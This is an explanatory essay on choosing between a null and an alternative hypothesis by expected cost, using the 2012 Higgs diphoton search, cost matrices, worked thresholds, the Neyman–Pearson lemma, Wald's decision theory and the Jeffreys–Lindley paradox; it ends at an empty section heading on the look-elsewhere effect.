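# Choosing between two hypotheses by expected cost: false discovery, missed discovery and the search for new phenomena

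## What is being decided, and what are the two ways to be wrong?

Bayesian decision theory is a method for choosing what to do when the facts are uncertain. The person deciding assigns a cost to each way an action can go wrong, weights each cost by the probability of the circumstances in which it would arise, and adds the results to get the action's expected cost. They then choose the action with the lowest expected cost. A factory inspector can use the method to decide whether to accept or reject a batch of goods after testing a few of them. In principle, a scientist can also use it to decide whether to say that some data show a new phenomenon.

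In the summer of 2012, a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has to decide whether to announce a new particle. Her experiment, CMS, records proton collisions and picks out those that produced a pair of photons. She computes a mass from each pair and plots the masses in a histogram. Known processes should give a smooth curve, but around 125 GeV (one GeV is roughly the mass of a proton) there are more pairs than expected. A new particle that decays into two photons would make a bump like this, but so could a chance excess of ordinary events. *Bayes and Frequentism* (Lyons, 2013) uses this histogram, which became part of the evidence for the Higgs boson, to illustrate the choice between two hypotheses.

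### The two errors

The null hypothesis, H0, is that nothing new is present. Here, this means the Standard Model, the established theory of particles and forces, accounts for the photon pairs without a Higgs boson. The alternative hypothesis, H1, is that the new phenomenon is present, in this case a Higgs boson in addition to the same known processes. If the physicist claims a discovery when H0 is true, she has made a false discovery, also called a Type I error or an error of the first kind. If she makes no claim when H1 is true, she has missed a discovery, which is a Type II error.

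How often each error happens depends on the rule for claiming a discovery. Physicists first reduce the data to one number, a test statistic, which tends to be larger if the new phenomenon is present. In a simple counting experiment, this can be the number of events. They then fix a critical value and claim a discovery only if the statistic exceeds it. The probability of exceeding it when H0 is true is alpha, the rule's Type I error rate. The probability of not exceeding it when H1 is true is beta. The power of the test is 1 − beta, the probability that the experiment will find a phenomenon that exists.

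Suppose the statistic follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that its average is 0 under H0 and 5 under H1. With a critical value of 5, alpha is about 3 in 10 million, but the power is only one half, so the experiment would miss a real particle as often as it found one. Lowering the critical value to 3 cuts beta to about 2% but raises alpha to about 1 in 740, more than four thousand times what it was. With the same data and statistic, the physicist can reduce alpha or beta only by increasing the other. More data or a better detector can reduce both, because they move the two distributions further apart. If the average under H1 were 8, a critical value of 5 would miss a real particle only about once in 740 experiments.

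Physicists can decline to claim a discovery without denying that the particle exists. Lyons writes that they claim a discovery when the data would be extremely improbable under H0, and exclude H1 when the data would be improbable under H1, usually at the 5% level. When the data are compatible with both hypotheses, they choose neither. If the only decision is whether to claim a discovery, excluding H1 and choosing neither hypothesis both count as not claiming, and both miss a discovery if the particle is real.

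### From prior to posterior

Alpha and beta describe how a rule performs over many uses. They do not give the probability that the new particle exists now that the physicist has seen her histogram. For that she needs Bayes's theorem. *Practical statistics for particle physics* (Barlow, 2019) illustrates the theorem with a beam of 90% pions and 10% kaons, two kinds of short-lived particle. The beam passes through a counter that should give a signal for pions and none for kaons, but it fails to respond to 5% of pions, and noise makes it respond to 5% of kaons. If a particle goes through and the counter gives no signal, how probable is it that the particle was a kaon?

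Out of 1,000 particles, 900 are pions, and 45 of those give no signal. The other 100 are kaons, and 95 of those give no signal. So 140 particles give no signal, and 95 of them, or 68%, are kaons.

Call "pion" H0 and "kaon" H1. The prior probability of H1, before the counter's result, is 10%. The likelihood of each hypothesis is the probability it gives to the observed result: 0.95 for a kaon and 0.05 for a pion. The posterior probability of H1, after the result, is 68%. The same sum is shorter in odds:

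posterior odds for H1 = likelihood ratio ÷ prior odds against H1

The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the prior odds are 9 to 1 against a kaon, so the posterior odds are 19 to 9 in favour. These odds are modest despite the strong evidence from the counter because kaons were rare in the population.

In the beam, the prior for each type of particle is its share of the mixture. No such mixture exists for the Higgs boson, since there is one universe and the particle either exists in it or does not. Frequentists define probability as the long-run frequency of a result in repeated trials, so they do not assign a probability to the Higgs boson's existence. Bayesians can assign one because they treat probability as a degree of belief, but two physicists may start from different priors and end with different posteriors. Deciding by expected cost requires posterior probabilities, so doing this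 in a search for new particles requires the Bayesian definition of probability.

### The p-value and the sigma scale

Particle physicists usually report the p-value, which is the probability, if H0 is true, of data at least as extreme as those observed. They fix the decision rule's alpha before seeing the data, then calculate the p-value and claim a discovery if it is no larger than alpha. Because the p-values in this field are tiny, physicists convert them to a number of standard deviations of a normal distribution, written sigma. Counting only the upper tail, one sigma is a p-value of about 16%, two sigma 2.3%, three sigma 0.13%, and five sigma about 3 in 10 million. Five sigma is the customary standard for a discovery, partly because weaker claims have often turned out to be false.

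A p-value is easy to mistake for the probability that H0 is true. Lyons notes that journalists, and even laboratory spokespersons, will announce a 99.9% probability that a particle exists when they should say that the data would be very unlikely if it did not. In Barlow's beam, only 5% of pions give no signal, so the p-value for the pion hypothesis is 5%, but the probability that a particle giving no signal is a pion is 32%. If kaons made up 1% of the beam instead of 10%, that probability would be 84%, but the p-value would still be 5% because it doesn't depend on how common kaons are.

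Robert Cousins's *Lectures on Statistics in Theory* (2018) gives a case in which prior belief matters even more. A model predicts three events on average in an experiment with no background, and the experiment records none. If the model is true, the chance of seeing no events is 5%. If it is false, there is nothing to see and the chance is 100%. The probability that the model is true after this result also depends on prior belief, so it need not be 5%. By Bayes's theorem, a physicist who had thought the model 99.9% probable should now think it 98% probable, while a sceptic who had given it 0.1% should now give it 0.005%.

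The p-value also leaves out the alternative. In the normal-distribution example, a measured value of 5 has the same five-sigma p-value whatever H1 predicts. If H1 predicts an average of 5, the data are about 270,000 times more probable under H1 than under H0. If H1 predicts 10, the two hypotheses fit equally well, as Lyons points out, and if it predicts more than 10 the data favour H0, five sigma or not. (Both hypotheses are then poor descriptions of the data, and the physicist would do well to look for a third.)

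### The cost matrix

Even a posterior probability is not enough to decide what to do. Cousins imagines a reader who is 99% sure of a model and has to choose an action on that basis, such as putting out a press release. He argues that the reader can't decide without also knowing how bad each error would be. A 1% chance of error may be acceptable for planning the next experiment but far too high for a public announcement.

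Lyons printed the missing ingredient as a small table, a cost matrix, which gives a cost to each pairing of an action with a true hypothesis:

| | H0 true | H1 true |
|---|---|---|
| **Accept H0** (no claim) | Correct choice: cost 0 | Failure to discover: cost B |
| **Reject H0** (claim a discovery) | False discovery claim: cost A | Correct choice: cost 0 |

A and B can be in any unit, as long as it is the same for both. Lyons expects A to be typically larger than B, so a false claim counts as worse than a missed discovery. The physicist combines the costs with the posterior probabilities and takes the action with the lower expected cost.

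Setting the cost of both correct decisions to zero doesn't change the result, even though a correct discovery is surely worth more than a correct silence. The psychologist Michael Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, works through the general case, with a separate value for each of the four cells, and finds that only two differences affect the choice. A is how much better it is to be right than wrong when nothing is there, and B is how much better it is when something is. B therefore includes the benefit of a true discovery, which the physicist loses by keeping quiet.

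Lyons sets out the method but reports that searches for new physics make "little or no usage" of it, because it needs priors and because realistic costs are hard to assign. Cousins likewise writes that particle physicists publish their results and stop well short of formally calculating what to decide. Yet whoever decides whether to use the word "discovery" still treats one error as worse than the other, with or without numbers. Anyone who wants to make that judgement explicit has to say where A and B would come from, and whether they have any place in a scientific conclusion.

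### Origins

People were weighing the two errors before modern statistics. Neyman (1956) credited the idea of a cost function for faulty judgements to Laplace, followed by Gauss. When Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson set out their theory of testing, they too went back to Laplace, who had asked how many votes a court of judges should need to convict a prisoner. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, observed that whether it is worse to convict the innocent or acquit the guilty depends on the punishment, on the danger from released criminals and on current ethical views. They did not think a test based on probability could show whether a particular hypothesis was true, so they looked for rules of behaviour that would not lead people wrong too often in the long run. Their main result, now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma, applies when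 neither hypothesis has unknown parameters. In that case, claiming H1 whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds a cut-off gives the smallest beta available for a chosen alpha. The lemma does not determine the cut-off, and they wrote that the balance between the errors "must be left to the investigator".

Neyman and Pearson deliberately left a gap in their mathematics for judgement. In *Some Thoughts on Statistical Inference* (1962), Pearson recalled that they had considered including prior information and the value of outcomes, but had found it "so rarely possible to give sure numerical values to these entities". They kept to probabilities that could be tied to frequencies.

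Abraham Wald, a mathematician at Columbia University, used losses to fill this gap. He outlined the theory in 1939 and gave it in full in *Statistical Decision Functions* (Wald, 1950). Every problem in the theory includes a function that gives the loss from each decision under each possible truth. Testing a hypothesis is the special case with two final decisions, accept or reject. If a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, the expected loss is alpha when H0 is true and beta when H1 is true, so the Neyman–Pearson error rates are the expected losses under one particular choice of loss function. Given prior probabilities as well, Wald could average the loss over the hypotheses and look for the rule with the smallest average, which he called a Bayes solution. But he wrote that the prior is usually unknown to the experimenter, if it exists at all, and that numerical losses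 may be difficult to set up, especially for accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis. These are the same two reasons Lyons gave 63 years after Wald's book.

The prior and the costs are both easier to obtain in signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s. According to Acoustics Today (2021), it began in the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors. Colleagues applied the work to human hearing, and others applied it to the decisions of radar operators. In a laboratory detection task, a listener says whether a faint tone was present. The experimenter sets the prior by choosing the fraction of trials that include the tone, and can set the costs by paying or fining the listener for each kind of answer.

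Outside the laboratory the costs can be very unequal. In Landy's example of an airport baggage screener, a false alarm means searching a suitcase and annoying a passenger, while a miss may mean a bomb on an aircraft. B is therefore far larger than A, the reverse of what Lyons expects in physics. The screener's costs favour raising the alarm on slight evidence, but the rarity of bombs favours requiring stronger evidence. For a physicist who thinks a new particle improbable and a false claim worse than a missed one, the prior and the costs both favour caution, but no experimenter tells her how large the prior or the costs should be.

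## How do costs and probabilities combine into a decision rule?

Suppose the physicist with the photon pairs has settled on a posterior probability for the new particle and on values for A and B. Only the two errors cost her anything, so

expected cost of claiming = A × P(H0 given the data)

and

expected cost of not claiming = B × P(H1 given the data)

She should claim a discovery when claiming has the lower expected cost. Write p for the posterior probability of H1. One of the two hypotheses must be true, so the posterior probability of H0 is 1 − p, and she should claim when A(1 − p) is less than Bp. Adding Ap to both sides gives A < (A + B)p, and therefore:

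claim a discovery when P(H1 given the data) > A/(A + B)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, so the researcher picks whichever hypothesis is more probable. Engineers call this the maximum a posteriori rule, according to TU Berlin's teaching text *The Bayes Decision Rule*. If a false discovery is 10 times as bad as a missed one, she needs a posterior probability above about 91%, and if it is 100 times as bad, above about 99.01%.

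Cousins's reader, who was 99% sure of a model and considering a press release, would fall just short of that last figure. In units of B, the expected cost is 100 × 0.01 = 1 for the press release and 0.99 for silence.

Some statisticians put the threshold on the probability of H0 instead. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) rejects H0 when its posterior probability is at most B/(A + B), the relative cost of a miss. With a cost ratio of 100, this threshold is about 1%. Delaunoy (2024), in *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference*, applies the same comparison to scientific theories and considers it much more harmful to refute a valid theory than to fail to reject an invalid one. If the valid theory is H0, this means A is much larger than B.

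### The rule as a demand on the evidence

The condition A(1 − p) < Bp also says that the posterior odds for H1, p/(1 − p), must exceed A/B. The posterior odds are the likelihood ratio divided by the prior odds against discovery, so the physicist should claim a discovery when

likelihood ratio > (A/B) × prior odds against discovery

Everything on the right can be written down before the experiment starts, since only the likelihood ratio depends on the data. Two physicists who agree on what each hypothesis predicts will calculate the same likelihood ratio, so if they disagree about claiming a discovery, they must differ over the prior, the costs or both.

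In Barlow's beam of pions and kaons, the prior odds were 9 to 1 in favour of a pion, but a particle that gave no signal had a likelihood ratio of 19 in favour of a kaon. Someone sorting the particles should therefore label this one a kaon only if a false kaon label is less than 19/9, or about 2.1, times as bad as a missed kaon.

### Rewards for being right

Landy's result, that only two differences among the four entries of the cost matrix matter, follows from the same comparison. Let C10 be the cost of choosing H1 when H0 is true, and so on, with the chosen hypothesis first and the true one second:

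| | H0 true | H1 true |
|---|---|---|
| **No claim** | C00 | C01 |
| **Claim a discovery** | C10 | C11 |

Claiming is now better when

C10 × P(H0 given the data) + C11 × P(H1 given the data) < C00 × P(H0 given the data) + C01 × P(H1 given the data)

Collecting the terms for each hypothesis gives

(C10 − C00) × P(H0 given the data) < (C01 − C11) × P(H1 given the data)

This is the earlier rule with A = C10 − C00 and B = C01 − C11. Ling and Sheng (2008) point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem* that adding the same constant to both entries in a column never changes the decision. The physicist can't choose which hypothesis is true, so a cost she would incur under H0 whatever she did shouldn't affect her decision.

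A reward for a true discovery makes C11 negative, which increases B. Suppose a false claim costs 1,000 units and a missed discovery costs 2, perhaps because a rival laboratory will find the particle later. If a true discovery is worth nothing in itself, B is 2, the cost ratio is 500 and the physicist needs a posterior probability of 99.8%. If a true discovery is worth 8 units, B is 2 − (−8) = 10, the cost ratio falls to 100 and she needs 99.0%.

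Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives an example with a different amount in every cell. A bank must approve or refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a fraudulent payment earns the bank $20, because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing a legitimate one loses $20, because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. Let H1 be fraud, so refusing the payment corresponds to claiming a discovery. For a payment of $1,000, A is 20 + 20 = $40 and B is 1,000 + 20 = $1,020, so the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud exceeds 40/1,060, or 3.8%. For a payment of $100, the threshold is 15.5%. The bank should often refuse a large payment even though it is probably legitimate, just as the physicist should often not claim a discovery even though the particle probably exists.

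Elkan also warns against measuring the entries from different baselines. One public set of German loan records comes with a cost of 5 for lending to someone who defaults, a cost of 1 for refusing someone who would have repaid, and zeros elsewhere. But refusing a loan leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so the two entries for refusal should be equal. The lost profit of 1 belongs in the matrix as a gain from lending to a good customer. Moving it there changes the bank's total accounts but, by the column rule, none of its decisions. Entering it in both places would count it twice. If the physicist enters her 8 units both as a reward for discovery and as a loss from missing one, she will get B = 18 and claim discoveries too readily.

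The rule also requires each error to cost more than the correct decision under the same hypothesis. If a false claim cost no more than making no claim when nothing was there, and a missed discovery still cost more than a correct claim, Elkan's analysis implies that it would be best to claim a discovery every time. For example, a laboratory that gained welcome publicity from every claim and lost nothing by withdrawing one would do best to claim a discovery whatever its data showed.

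### A worked example

In the earlier example, the measured value x follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 under H0 or 5 under H1. If the prior probability of H1 is 1%, the prior odds against it are 99 to 1. If a false discovery is also 100 times as bad as a missed one, the likelihood ratio of H1 to H0 must exceed 100 × 99 = 9,900 to justify claiming a discovery.

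Dividing one normal curve by the other gives

likelihood ratio = exp(5x − 12.5)

The natural logarithm of 9,900 is 9.20, so the physicist should claim a discovery when 5x − 12.5 is more than 9.20. This puts the threshold for x at 4.34 sigma.

The table gives the calculation for four possible measurements, with costs in units of B:

| x | Likelihood ratio | P(H1 given x) | Expected cost of claiming | Expected cost of not claiming |
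|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 11% | 89 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1,800 | 95% | 5.2 | 0.95 |
| 4.34 | 9,900 | 99.0% | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 268,000 | 99.96% | 0.04 | 1.00 |

At three sigma, the evidence is too weak to overcome prior odds of 99 to 1 against the particle, so it probably does not exist. At four sigma it probably does, but the expected cost of claiming a discovery is still more than five times that of making no claim. The two hypotheses become equally probable at 3.42 sigma. Between that point and 4.34 sigma, the physicist should consider the particle more likely than not to exist but still make no claim.

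### The cost of a rule before the data arrive

So far the physicist has had her data in hand. Before the experiment, she can ask how much a given rule will cost her on average, over both hypotheses and all the data they could produce. This is the Bayes risk. The probability of a false discovery is P(H0) × alpha, and that of a missed one is P(H1) × beta, so

Bayes risk = P(H0) × A × alpha + P(H1) × B × beta

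In the worked example, in units of B, this is 99 × alpha + 0.01 × beta. The results for several thresholds are:

| Claim when x exceeds | alpha | beta | Cost from false discoveries | Cost from missed discoveries | Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00135 | 0.023 | 0.1336 | 0.0002 | 0.134 |
| 4.34 | 0.000007 | 0.25 | 0.0007 | 0.0025 | 0.0033 |
| 5 | 0.0000003 | 0.50 | 0.00003 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
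| Never claim | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

A three-sigma rule finds nearly every real particle, but with these costs and this prior its Bayes risk is about 13 times that of never claiming a discovery. The five-sigma rule has half the Bayes risk of never claiming a discovery, but about one and a half times that of the 4.34-sigma rule, because it misses half of all real particles instead of a quarter.

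The threshold of 4.34 came from minimising the expected cost for one measurement at a time, but it also has the lowest Bayes risk of any rule. Pericchi and Pereira (2013) prove a general version of this in *Changing the paradigm of fixed significance levels*, building on a result by the statistician Morris DeGroot. If the physicist never claims a discovery, the Bayes risk is P(H1) × B. Adding a value of x to the set on which she claims a discovery raises the risk by P(H0) × A times the value's probability under H0, and lowers it by P(H1) × B times its probability under H1. To minimise the risk, she should add exactly the values that lower it more than they raise it. Those are the values whose likelihood ratio exceeds (A/B) × prior odds against discovery, which is the rule she already had.

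This sum must include the priors. Delaunoy writes the expected cost as A × alpha + B × beta, without them, and states that the rule based on posterior probabilities minimises it. That is true only if the two hypotheses have equal prior probabilities. In the worked example, minimising the sum without the priors would put the threshold at 3.42, where the actual Bayes risk is nearly ten times its minimum.

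A physicist who already has her data needs only the posterior probability given those data to make her decision, not the Bayes risk. *Asymptotic Bayes Optimality of Sparse Multiple Testing Procedures under One-Factor Dependence* (2026) distinguishes the posterior probability, which comes from one set of observations, from the Bayes risk, which requires averaging over every set that could have occurred. The Bayes risk is useful for comparing rules or experiments in advance.

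Both calculations extend to many decisions at once, such as a search for signals at thousands of places. *Bayesian Model Pursuit and Near-Oracle Sparse Signal Discovery Under Dependence* (2026) assigns one loss to every false discovery and another to every missed discovery, and adds them over all the tests. If both losses are 1, the Bayes risk is the expected number of wrong decisions. Because the losses add, the best policy is to compare the posterior probability for each place separately with the threshold A/(A + B). But if the measurements are correlated, each of these probabilities depends on the data from all the places. Adding the losses assumes that a laboratory's tenth false claim does as much harm as its first, which may not be true.

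### Changing the costs and the prior

For the two normal distributions in the example, the best threshold is

x = 2.5 + ln[(A/B) × prior odds against discovery]/5

The 2.5 is the point halfway between the two means, where the likelihood ratio is 1. Because the formula contains a logarithm, making the cost ratio ten times larger raises the threshold by only 0.46. The table gives the threshold for a range of cost ratios and priors:

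| Cost ratio A/B | P(H1) = 50% | P(H1) = 10% | P(H1) = 1% | P(H1) = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.50 | 2.94 | 3.42 | 3.88 |
| 10 | 2.96 | 3.40 | 3.88 | 4.34 |
| 100 | 3.42 | 3.86 | 4.34 | 4.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.88 | 4.32 | 4.80 | 5.26 |

The same thresholds recur along the diagonals. A physicist with a cost ratio of 100 who gives the particle a 1% chance should use the same threshold as one with a cost ratio of 10 who gives it a 0.1% chance. Ling and Sheng describe priors and costs as interchangeable, because doubling the prior probability of H1 has the same effect as doubling B or halving A. Strictly, this is true of the prior odds, but the difference is tiny for a rare phenomenon. Nobody can therefore work out a physicist's costs from her threshold without also knowing her prior.

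With a 1% prior, raising the cost ratio from 10 to 1,000 moves the threshold only from 3.88 to 4.80, but the error rates change much more. Alpha falls from about 5 in 100,000 to 8 in 10 million, and the chance of missing a real particle rises from 13% to 42%.

Suppose the right cost ratio is 100. If she uses 10, her Bayes risk is 0.0065, twice the minimum. If she uses 1,000, it is 0.0043, about a third above the minimum. In this example, a rough cost ratio is enough to avoid the worst rules, and guessing too high is safer than guessing too low.

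The posterior probabilities also have to be right, and the Brier score, a common way of scoring them, is directly connected to costs. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. *Calibration without labels* derives it by taking the expected cost of acting on the forecasts, averaging over every possible relative cost of a miss from 0 to 1, and doubling the result. A low Brier score therefore means that decisions based on the forecasts would have a low expected cost on average across that range. It doesn't guarantee good decisions at a cost ratio of 100, which corresponds to one narrow part of the range.

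*Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) plots expected cost against the critical value for a factory that tests its devices. H0 is that a device is good, and H1 is that it is faulty. The prior is the proportion of good devices, which the factory can estimate by sampling. The expected cost is the same two-term sum as the Bayes risk above. For normal distributions, Machete gives a formula for the critical value that minimizes expected cost, which is 4.34 in the physicist's example.

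Machete inverts the cost ratio, dividing the cost of passing a faulty device (B) by the cost of rejecting a good one (A). The best critical value falls as this ratio rises, because a factory that has more to lose from missing a fault should reject devices on weaker evidence. In both plotted cases, the best critical value is below 1.5, which corresponds to an alpha above about 0.07. This is laxer than the 0.05 customary in many sciences, and Machete uses it to question proposals to tighten the custom to 0.005. Raising the critical value above the best one increases the expected cost.

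The best critical value can be below 1.5 only if weak evidence is enough. An alpha of about 0.07 at a critical value of 1.5 implies that the test statistic has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for good devices. If its mean for faulty devices is m, the best critical value is m/2 + ln(K)/m, where K is A/B times the prior odds against a fault. This is below 1.5 only if ln(K) is less than 1.5m − m²/2, which is never more than 1.125. So K must be below about 3.1, whatever m is. In the physicist's example, K is 9,900. Machete's curves are a fair objection to using a single strict threshold in every field, but they do not support a lax threshold in a search where the phenomenon is improbable and false claims are costly.

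### Fixing alpha instead

The Neyman-Pearson lemma also uses a cut-off on the likelihood ratio, but there the investigator sets it by choosing alpha. A Bayesian works out the cut-off from her prior and costs, and accepts whatever alpha follows.

The two calculations minimise the same expression, apart from constants. In their proof, Neyman and Pearson looked for the set of data values that minimises alpha − k × (1 − beta), where k is a constant. This equals alpha + k × beta minus the constant k. Dividing the Bayes risk by P(H0) × A also gives alpha + k × beta, with k equal to (P(H1) × B) / (P(H0) × A). Neyman and Pearson set k afterwards to get the alpha they wanted, so they did not have to interpret it. For a Bayesian, k is the inverse of the likelihood ratio needed for a claim.

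*The Search for Truth through Data* (2019) explains the connection using a curve of power against alpha. Each point on the curve represents a most powerful test, and the slope there is the likelihood ratio at the test's cut-off. The Bayes risk is lowest where the slope equals (A/B) × prior odds against discovery. In the worked example this slope is 9,900, so near the 4.34 threshold, raising alpha by one in a million adds about one percentage point of power, and the cost of the extra false discoveries equals the benefit of the extra true ones. At five sigma, raising alpha by one in 10 million adds more than two percentage points of power, and the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

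Fixing alpha is attractive because it requires neither a prior nor a cost matrix. TU Berlin lists radar and the screening of hypotheses as typical uses. But fixing alpha doesn't entirely avoid the choice of prior and costs. A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well under both hypotheses and better under one. Wald showed that, under mild conditions, every admissible rule is the Bayes rule for some prior. Anyone using an admissible rule with a fixed alpha is therefore acting as if they had a particular combination of prior and costs, whether or not they would endorse it.

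That combination can also change unintentionally. Pericchi and Pereira give an example in which individual measurements have a standard deviation of 3, and their mean is −1 under H0 and 1 under H1. The investigators want an alpha of 0.05 and a beta of about 0.1, so their statistician plans 20 measurements. This gives a beta of 0.091, and they will reject H0 if the average is above 0.10. But they collect 100 measurements, which turn out to cost no more than 20. If the statistician keeps alpha at 0.05, beta drops to 0.00000026, and a false rejection under H0 becomes almost 200,000 times as likely as a miss under H1. They would now reject H0 if the average were −0.5, even though that is much closer to −1 than to 1.

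Pericchi and Pereira prefer to keep the relative weight of the two errors fixed and let alpha change. In the original design, with 20 measurements, an alpha of 0.05 was the best choice for someone who gave beta 0.63 times the weight of alpha. With the same weights and 100 measurements, the rule is to reject H0 if the average is above 0.02. Alpha is then 0.00033 and beta about 0.0006, so the extra data reduce both error probabilities instead of only one. They argue that this answers the common complaint that nobody knows what weights to use, because whoever planned the experiment has already chosen them. This works only if the planners considered both error rates and did not just use 0.05 out of custom.

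The same thing happens in the physicist's example. If more data moved the mean under H1 from 5 to 8, her best threshold would rise from 4.34 to 5.15. With a threshold based on costs, her Bayes risk would keep falling towards zero as she collected more data, whereas a fixed five-sigma rule would never let it fall below about 0.00003, because alpha would stay the same.

*Neyman-Pearson lemma for Bayes factors* (2021) traces the idea of using a weighted sum of the two errors, instead of a fixed alpha, to Dennis Lindley in 1953, Erich Lehmann in 1958 and Leonard Savage in 1961. It also extends the original lemma to hypotheses with unknown parameters, such as the existence of a particle whose signal could be weak or strong. The investigator averages the error rates over the possible values of the parameters and uses the Bayes factor instead of the likelihood ratio. For a given average alpha, a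 cut-off on the Bayes factor then gives the highest average power.

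## What if the size of the effect is unknown, or the apparatus may be at fault?

In the worked example, the physicist knew that her measurement would average 5 if the particle existed, but real alternatives are rarely so definite. Before 2012 the Standard Model did not fix the mass of the Higgs boson, and a theory that adds a new force often leaves open both the mass of its particle and how often collisions produce it. Statisticians call a hypothesis simple if it has no unknown parameters and composite if it covers a range of values. Cousins (2014), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, writes that particle physicists usually test a simple H0 against a composite H1.

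A composite H1 gives the data a different probability for each possible size of the effect. A Bayesian averages these probabilities, weighting each by the prior probability of that size. Dividing the average by the probability of the data under H0 gives the Bayes factor, which replaces the likelihood ratio in the decision rule. Using only the best-fitting size would bias the comparison toward H1, because the physicist would be choosing the size after seeing the data.

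### The penalty for a wide prior

Suppose the effect is zero under H0 and, under H1, equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width W. The physicist measures it as x, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s, so the significance of her result is z = x/s. Under H0, the probability density of x is

exp(−z²/2) / (s√(2π))

Under H1, each possible effect gives a normal curve of the same shape, centred on that effect. To average over the range, she integrates over the possible effects and divides by W. If the range extends a few s to either side of x, the integral is 1 and the average is simply 1/W. Dividing this by the density under H0 gives

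Bayes factor = √(2π) × (s/W) × exp(z²/2) ≈ 2.51 (s/W) exp(z²/2)

The exponential is the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting effect, about 268,000 at five sigma. The factor 2.51 s/W is roughly the fraction of the prior range that the data still allow. It is often called the Ockham factor because it counts against a hypothesis that could have fitted many other results.

With the earlier prior of 1% for H1 and a cost ratio of 100, a claim requires a Bayes factor above 9,900. The table shows what happens to a five-sigma result as the prior gets wider, with costs in units of B:

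| W | Bayes factor at five sigma | P(H1 given the data) | Expected cost of claiming | Expected cost of not claiming | Sigma needed to claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10s | 67,300 | 99.85% | 0.15 | 1.00 | 4.60 |
| 100s | 6,730 | 98.5% | 1.5 | 0.99 | 5.08 |
| 1,000s | 673 | 87% | 13 | 0.87 | 5.51 |
| 1,000,000s | 0.67 | 0.7% | 99 | 0.007 | 6.65 |

The physicist should claim a discovery if W is 10s but not if it is 1,000s. The decision changes at about 68s.

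### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

When W is 1,000,000 times s, the Bayes factor is below 1, so a five-sigma result is evidence for H0, even though its p-value does not depend on W.

Collecting more data can cause the same reversal. The error s shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements while W stays fixed, so 10,000 times as much data turns a search with W = 10s into one with W = 1,000s. A five-sigma result would justify a claim in the smaller experiment but not in the larger one. Harold Jeffreys, who developed this kind of Bayesian test, described the discrepancy in the 1930s, and Dennis Lindley presented it as a paradox in 1957. Cousins recounts that Lindley left out the width of the prior and that M. S. Bartlett put it back the same year.

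The paradox arises because five sigma means a much smaller effect in the larger experiment. If the range starts at zero and W is 1,000s, effects larger than 10s have a 99% probability under H1, so a measurement of 5s is surprising under both H1 and H0. The paradox concerns results that stay at the same number of sigma as the data accumulate. If a real effect has a fixed size, z keeps growing and the exponential soon outweighs the penalty.

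*On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox* (2013) treats the paradox as a warning about improper priors, such as a flat prior over an unlimited range. As W grows without limit, the Bayes factor falls to zero whatever the data. Many statisticians instead see the paradox as an irreconcilable conflict between Bayesian and frequentist testing.

Cousins argues that particle physicists cannot dismiss the paradox as a curiosity. It arises when the measurement error is much larger than the range of effects allowed by H0 and much smaller than the range allowed by H1. One of his examples is a search, begun in the 1980s, for decays of the long-lived neutral kaon into a muon and an electron. Earlier experiments had ruled out rates above about 1 in 10⁸. An extension of the Standard Model allowed a rate of about 1 in 10¹⁷, far too low to detect, so Cousins counts that possibility as part of H0. The first version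 of the experiment reached an error of about 1 in 10¹¹.

Cousins gave a new force about a 1% chance and put the width of his prior at around 1 in 10⁸, or 1,000 times the error. With a flat prior of that width, a five-sigma signal would have left him 87% sure of a new force, as in the table. If the experiment had reached its proposed sensitivity of 1 in 10¹², a five-sigma signal would have left him only 40% sure. Both percentages rely on the normal approximation, which is rough for a handful of rare decays.

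### Can H0 be exactly true?

The calculation assigns a positive prior probability to an effect of exactly zero. The statistician José Bernardo rejects this in *Comment on "Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited"* (2009), arguing that if the true effect is very small but not zero, the test can wrongly favour H0, and the researcher cannot control when this happens.

Bernardo considers the loss from acting as if the effect were zero. This loss grows with the discrepancy between the true model and H0, instead of being a fixed B for every missed effect. For a normal measurement with a flat prior, the expected loss is (1 + z²)/2, which does not depend on W. He suggests rejecting H0 when the expected loss exceeds a limit such as the natural logarithm of 100, or 4.6, which corresponds to a threshold of about 2.9 sigma. A five-sigma threshold would require a limit of 13.

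Robert, Chopin and Rousseau (2009), in *Rejoinder*, accept much of Bernardo's criticism but decline to give up Bayes factors. Cousins points out that Bernardo's fixed limit has the same drawback as a fixed alpha, because more data do not make false rejections rarer. At 2.9 sigma, counting both tails, false rejections occur in about one in 240 tests of a true H0.

Cousins's main reply is that physicists often do believe H0. The statistician Joseph Kadane reported that in 15 years of looking, he had found only one precise null hypothesis he could seriously believe, in a test of an astrologer. Physicists, by contrast, presume that the photon's mass is exactly zero. They also expect the Standard Model to be a limiting case of any deeper theory, much as Newton's mechanics is the low-speed limit of relativity. H0 does not have to be a single point, provided that the effects it allows are much smaller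 than the measurement error.

Physicists also would not dismiss a tiny departure from H0 as unimportant. In the late 1970s, an experiment at the SLAC laboratory in California measured a left–right asymmetry of about 1 in 10,000 in the scattering of electrons, which confirmed the theory uniting the electromagnetic and weak forces. But Cousins accepts that some null hypotheses are artificial. When physicists searched for top quarks produced singly, H0 was the Standard Model without a process that nearly everyone expected to find. Assigning H0 a large prior probability would have misrepresented what they believed.

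### The look-elsewhere effect

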